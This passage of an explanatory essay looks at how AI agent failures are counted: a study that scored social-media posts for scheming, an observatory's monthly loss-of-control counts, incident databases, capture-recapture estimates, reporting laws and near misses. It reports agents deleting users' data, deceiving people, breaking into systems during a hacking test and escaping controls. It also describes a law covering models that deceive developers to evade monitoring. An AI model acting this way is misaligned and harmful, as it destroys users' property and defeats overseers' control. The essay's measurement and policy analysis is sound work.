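1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X, the social network formerly called Twitter, dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420 posts, which the paper also calls transcripts.
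3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than an ordinary error. After the removal of experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or higher.
4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. Claude therefore judged the posts about as well as a person would.

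Because so few posts qualify, even a low error rate could account for many of them. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, about 183 of the 895 it accepted would be mistakes, and a check of 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would leave 182.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, but some was more severe. Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs, when asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have caused the more severe harms by misunderstanding instructions rather than by scheming. This matters little for a count of failures, because the harm occurred whatever the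 cause, but it matters more for anyone using the 698 cases as evidence that agents deceive people.

### Why a 4.9-fold rise may not mean worse agents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

amount of use × failure rate × share of failures recorded.

The count of reported failures rises with agent use, people's readiness to report failures, and the failure rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that agent use grew 2.5 times over the period and people became 1.5 times as ready to report failures. Together these would raise the count 3.75 times, so the failure rate would have to rise only about 1.3 times (4.9 / 3.75) to produce the 4.9-fold increase. If reporting habits stayed the same, fivefold growth in use would mean that the failure rate fell slightly, while a doubling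 of use would mean that it rose almost 2.5 times.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing public interest. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or higher rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't due only to more talk about AI.

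It doesn't rule out growth in the use of agents as an explanation, though. People may post complaints about a chatbot's answers, but a chatbot without tools can't delete their files. If people switched from chatbots to agents, a larger share of complaints would involve serious misbehaviour even if each agent was as reliable as before. Several popular agent products, including OpenClaw, came out during the study.

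The best available figures suggest that growth in use could explain the whole rise in the count of failures. If the growth in Stein's download figures was steady, downloads of agent tools rose about fivefold in the four months between the study's first and last months. Downloads are a poor measure of actions, so this doesn't prove that the failure rate stayed level, but it makes a large increase in the rate hard to infer from the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim to have measured a change in the rate.

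### The summer counts

CLTR now runs this kind of search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets don't appear to have reported a count for the autumn.

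The near-doubling of incidents in July, which made headlines, followed a low count in June. July's 306 incidents averaged 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month covered by *Scheming in the wild*, which had 319 incidents. The 30 days to 7 August averaged a record 11.3 a day, only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

Agent use grew much more than 8% between March and August. OpenAI's count of weekly agent users alone doubled between early June and late July, although the later figure included a new product. Recorded incidents per user therefore probably fell. Agents may have become more reliable, but people may also have lost interest in posting about failures such as deleted files, or the newer users may have been office workers who don't post on X. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases.

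The observatory also found that a growing share of incidents were severe, judged by the degree of deception or misalignment. This is more worrying than the total, since growth in use alone would raise minor and severe cases in proportion. But the severe share may also have grown because people became more selective about what they post. The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems publicly, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

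### Databases built from the news

Older databases rely mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which also takes reports from the public, includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026, according to its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, but not all entries involve agents. Entry 1,697, for example, is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

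The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and label AI incidents in news articles. By the end of October 2026, it listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). That is eleven times the AI Incident Database's highest entry number, partly because the software applies the label "incident" very broadly. For example, it labelled a 5% cut in Barclays' workforce an AI incident because the bank's use of AI had led to job losses.

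The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This measure adjusts for the amount of AI news but not for the amount of AI use, so it could fall just because journalists are writing more about AI companies' stock prices.

News coverage favours deaths, large losses and good stories. An agent breaking a rule while editing code rarely involves any of these, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database included only a small fraction of their cases. Neither database's total can therefore be used as a count of agent failures.

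### Estimating the number missed

When two lists of incidents are incomplete, researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from both by checking how many the lists share. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 appear on both. List A therefore includes 30 of list B's 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, there must be about 1,000 in total. The two lists together hold 320, so about 680 are missing. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the estimated total is

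n₁ × n₂ / m.

The estimate is reliable only if incidents on list B are no more likely than others to be on list A. This condition fails when both lists draw on the same news. Suppose again that there are 1,000 incidents, but only 250 reach the news. List A includes 200 of those and list B includes 150, with 120 on both. The formula gives 200 × 150 / 120, or 250, which is the number of incidents in the news rather than the total. The two lists together contain 230 incidents, so only 20 would seem to be missing, when 770 actually are.

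In an extreme case, one list is copied from another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Every incident on the tracker also appears in the database, so comparing the two would suggest that the database has missed nothing.

Lists that cover different kinds of incident cause the opposite error. If one list contains mostly coding failures posted on X and the other mostly injuries reported in newspapers, few incidents will appear on both, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The small overlap between *Scheming in the wild* and the AI Incident Database is therefore a poor basis for estimating the total.

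A better pair would cover the same kind of failure but find it in different ways. For example, a provider could search its own records for deleted files and compare the results with users' complaints about deletions. The lists would still not be fully independent, because a spectacular failure is more likely to appear on both, so the estimate would probably be too low. Matching cases across the lists would also be hard when researchers remove usernames to protect privacy, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues do.

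### What the law requires companies to report

Laws could fill some of the gaps by requiring companies to report failures they would rather keep private. The table, based largely on definitions that Sidhu and colleagues collected, compares the two databases with three laws.

| | What counts | Who reports | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Anyone | No deadline |
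| OECD monitor | Harm, or events that could lead to harm, in the news | Journalists, in effect | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
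| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, as the governor announced in December 2025 |

None of the three laws would require the purchasing company to report its 4,000 chairs. Its agent probably doesn't count as a high-risk system under the EU law, and the two American laws apply to developers of the most capable models, not to their customers. Most deployments in ordinary businesses fall outside these laws for the same reasons.

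Article 73 will probably produce few reports until the EU's delayed obligations for high-risk systems begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Separate rules cover serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has published a form for reporting them.

The one kind of event that California's law covers before it does any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. It is debatable whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a hacking test, though not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI. An earlier version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage.

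The short deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they don't help with failures that nobody notices. Anthropic didn't find a January intrusion by one of its models until August. Even a prompt report may be too slow in an emergency, when Shaffer Shane and colleagues think governments may need information within hours or minutes.

Researchers at the observatory want AI companies to have a legal duty to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents. Dixon and Frase, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, go further and favour mandatory reporting of every incident, however small. Reporting everything could reveal harms that look trivial individually but are serious in aggregate, though the number of reports would be a problem. If 2,000 companies used the same purchasing agent and each had one bad order a day, they would file 730,000 reports a year about that agent alone.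 An authority could handle that many only if software summarised the small failures and people read the serious ones.

### Near misses

When a manager deletes the purchasing agent's order for 180 unneeded boxes of paper, the company has a near miss. The AI Incident Database might accept the case, but the EU's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although established high-risk industries track near misses routinely.

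Aviation shows how failures can be counted. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) includes in its monthly statistics both accidents and cases in which aircraft came too close together or risked colliding. In its mid-year review, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) compares voluntary safety reports with the amount of flying. It found that reports of aircraft coming too close were falling while air traffic was rising. That is much better news than a fall in reports alone, which could simply reflect less flying. No public count of agent failures includes a comparable figure for how much agents are used.

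Near misses are useful because they are far more common than harmful failures. Suppose the company has 100 bad orders a month and reviewers catch 99 of them on average. Two or more would still get through in about a quarter of months by luck, so the company couldn't tell from the harmful orders whether its agent had become worse. It could tell immediately if the number of near misses jumped from 99 to 198.

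But a count of near misses can also be misleading. Suppose the agent stays the same and the reviewers become careless, so that they catch 98 of every 100 bad orders instead of 99. The number of bad orders that get through doubles from one to two, but near misses fall from 99 to 98, which would look to the company like a slight improvement. It would also need to check a sample of approved orders to find out how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

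A company that starts reviewing orders will also record more near misses than one that never reviews them. If regulators or customers treat a high number as a sign of a dangerous agent, companies will have a reason to review less.

### One incident or 2,000

If a faulty update to the purchasing agent made all 2,000 companies that use it place 30 unwanted orders each, a database could record one fault, 2,000 affected companies or 60,000 unwanted orders. Sidhu and colleagues describe the choice among these as an open problem, and existing lists make different choices.

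To avoid counting several posts about one event as separate incidents, *Scheming in the wild* merged reports that had sufficiently similar wording and involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. If one faulty update made an agent delete files at 50 companies, this method could count some of those cases as a single incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it may merge separate events and miss duplicates.

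The OECD's monitor instead groups news articles into incidents. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* records the observatory's roughly 300 July cases as one incident, because they reached the news as one story. The monitor may count other events twice. A September entry about OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems escaping their controls looks like a second record of the summer's break-ins.

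The choice of what to count affects what anyone can learn from the total. A developer deciding what to repair needs the number of faults, while an insurer needs the number of bad orders. People who worry about correlated failures need to know how many deployments each fault reached. If a database counts only affected companies, a year in which 2,000 companies had unrelated problems looks the same as a year in which one update caused problems at all of them.

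Recording both the fault and the affected deployments would solve this, but somebody has to discover that the cases share a cause. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems would help, because it has fields for the product's identifier and software version. An authority that received 50 reports about the same version could start looking for a common fault. The form doesn't cover the purchasing agent, so only the vendor could connect those cases, and only if enough of its 2,000 customers complained.
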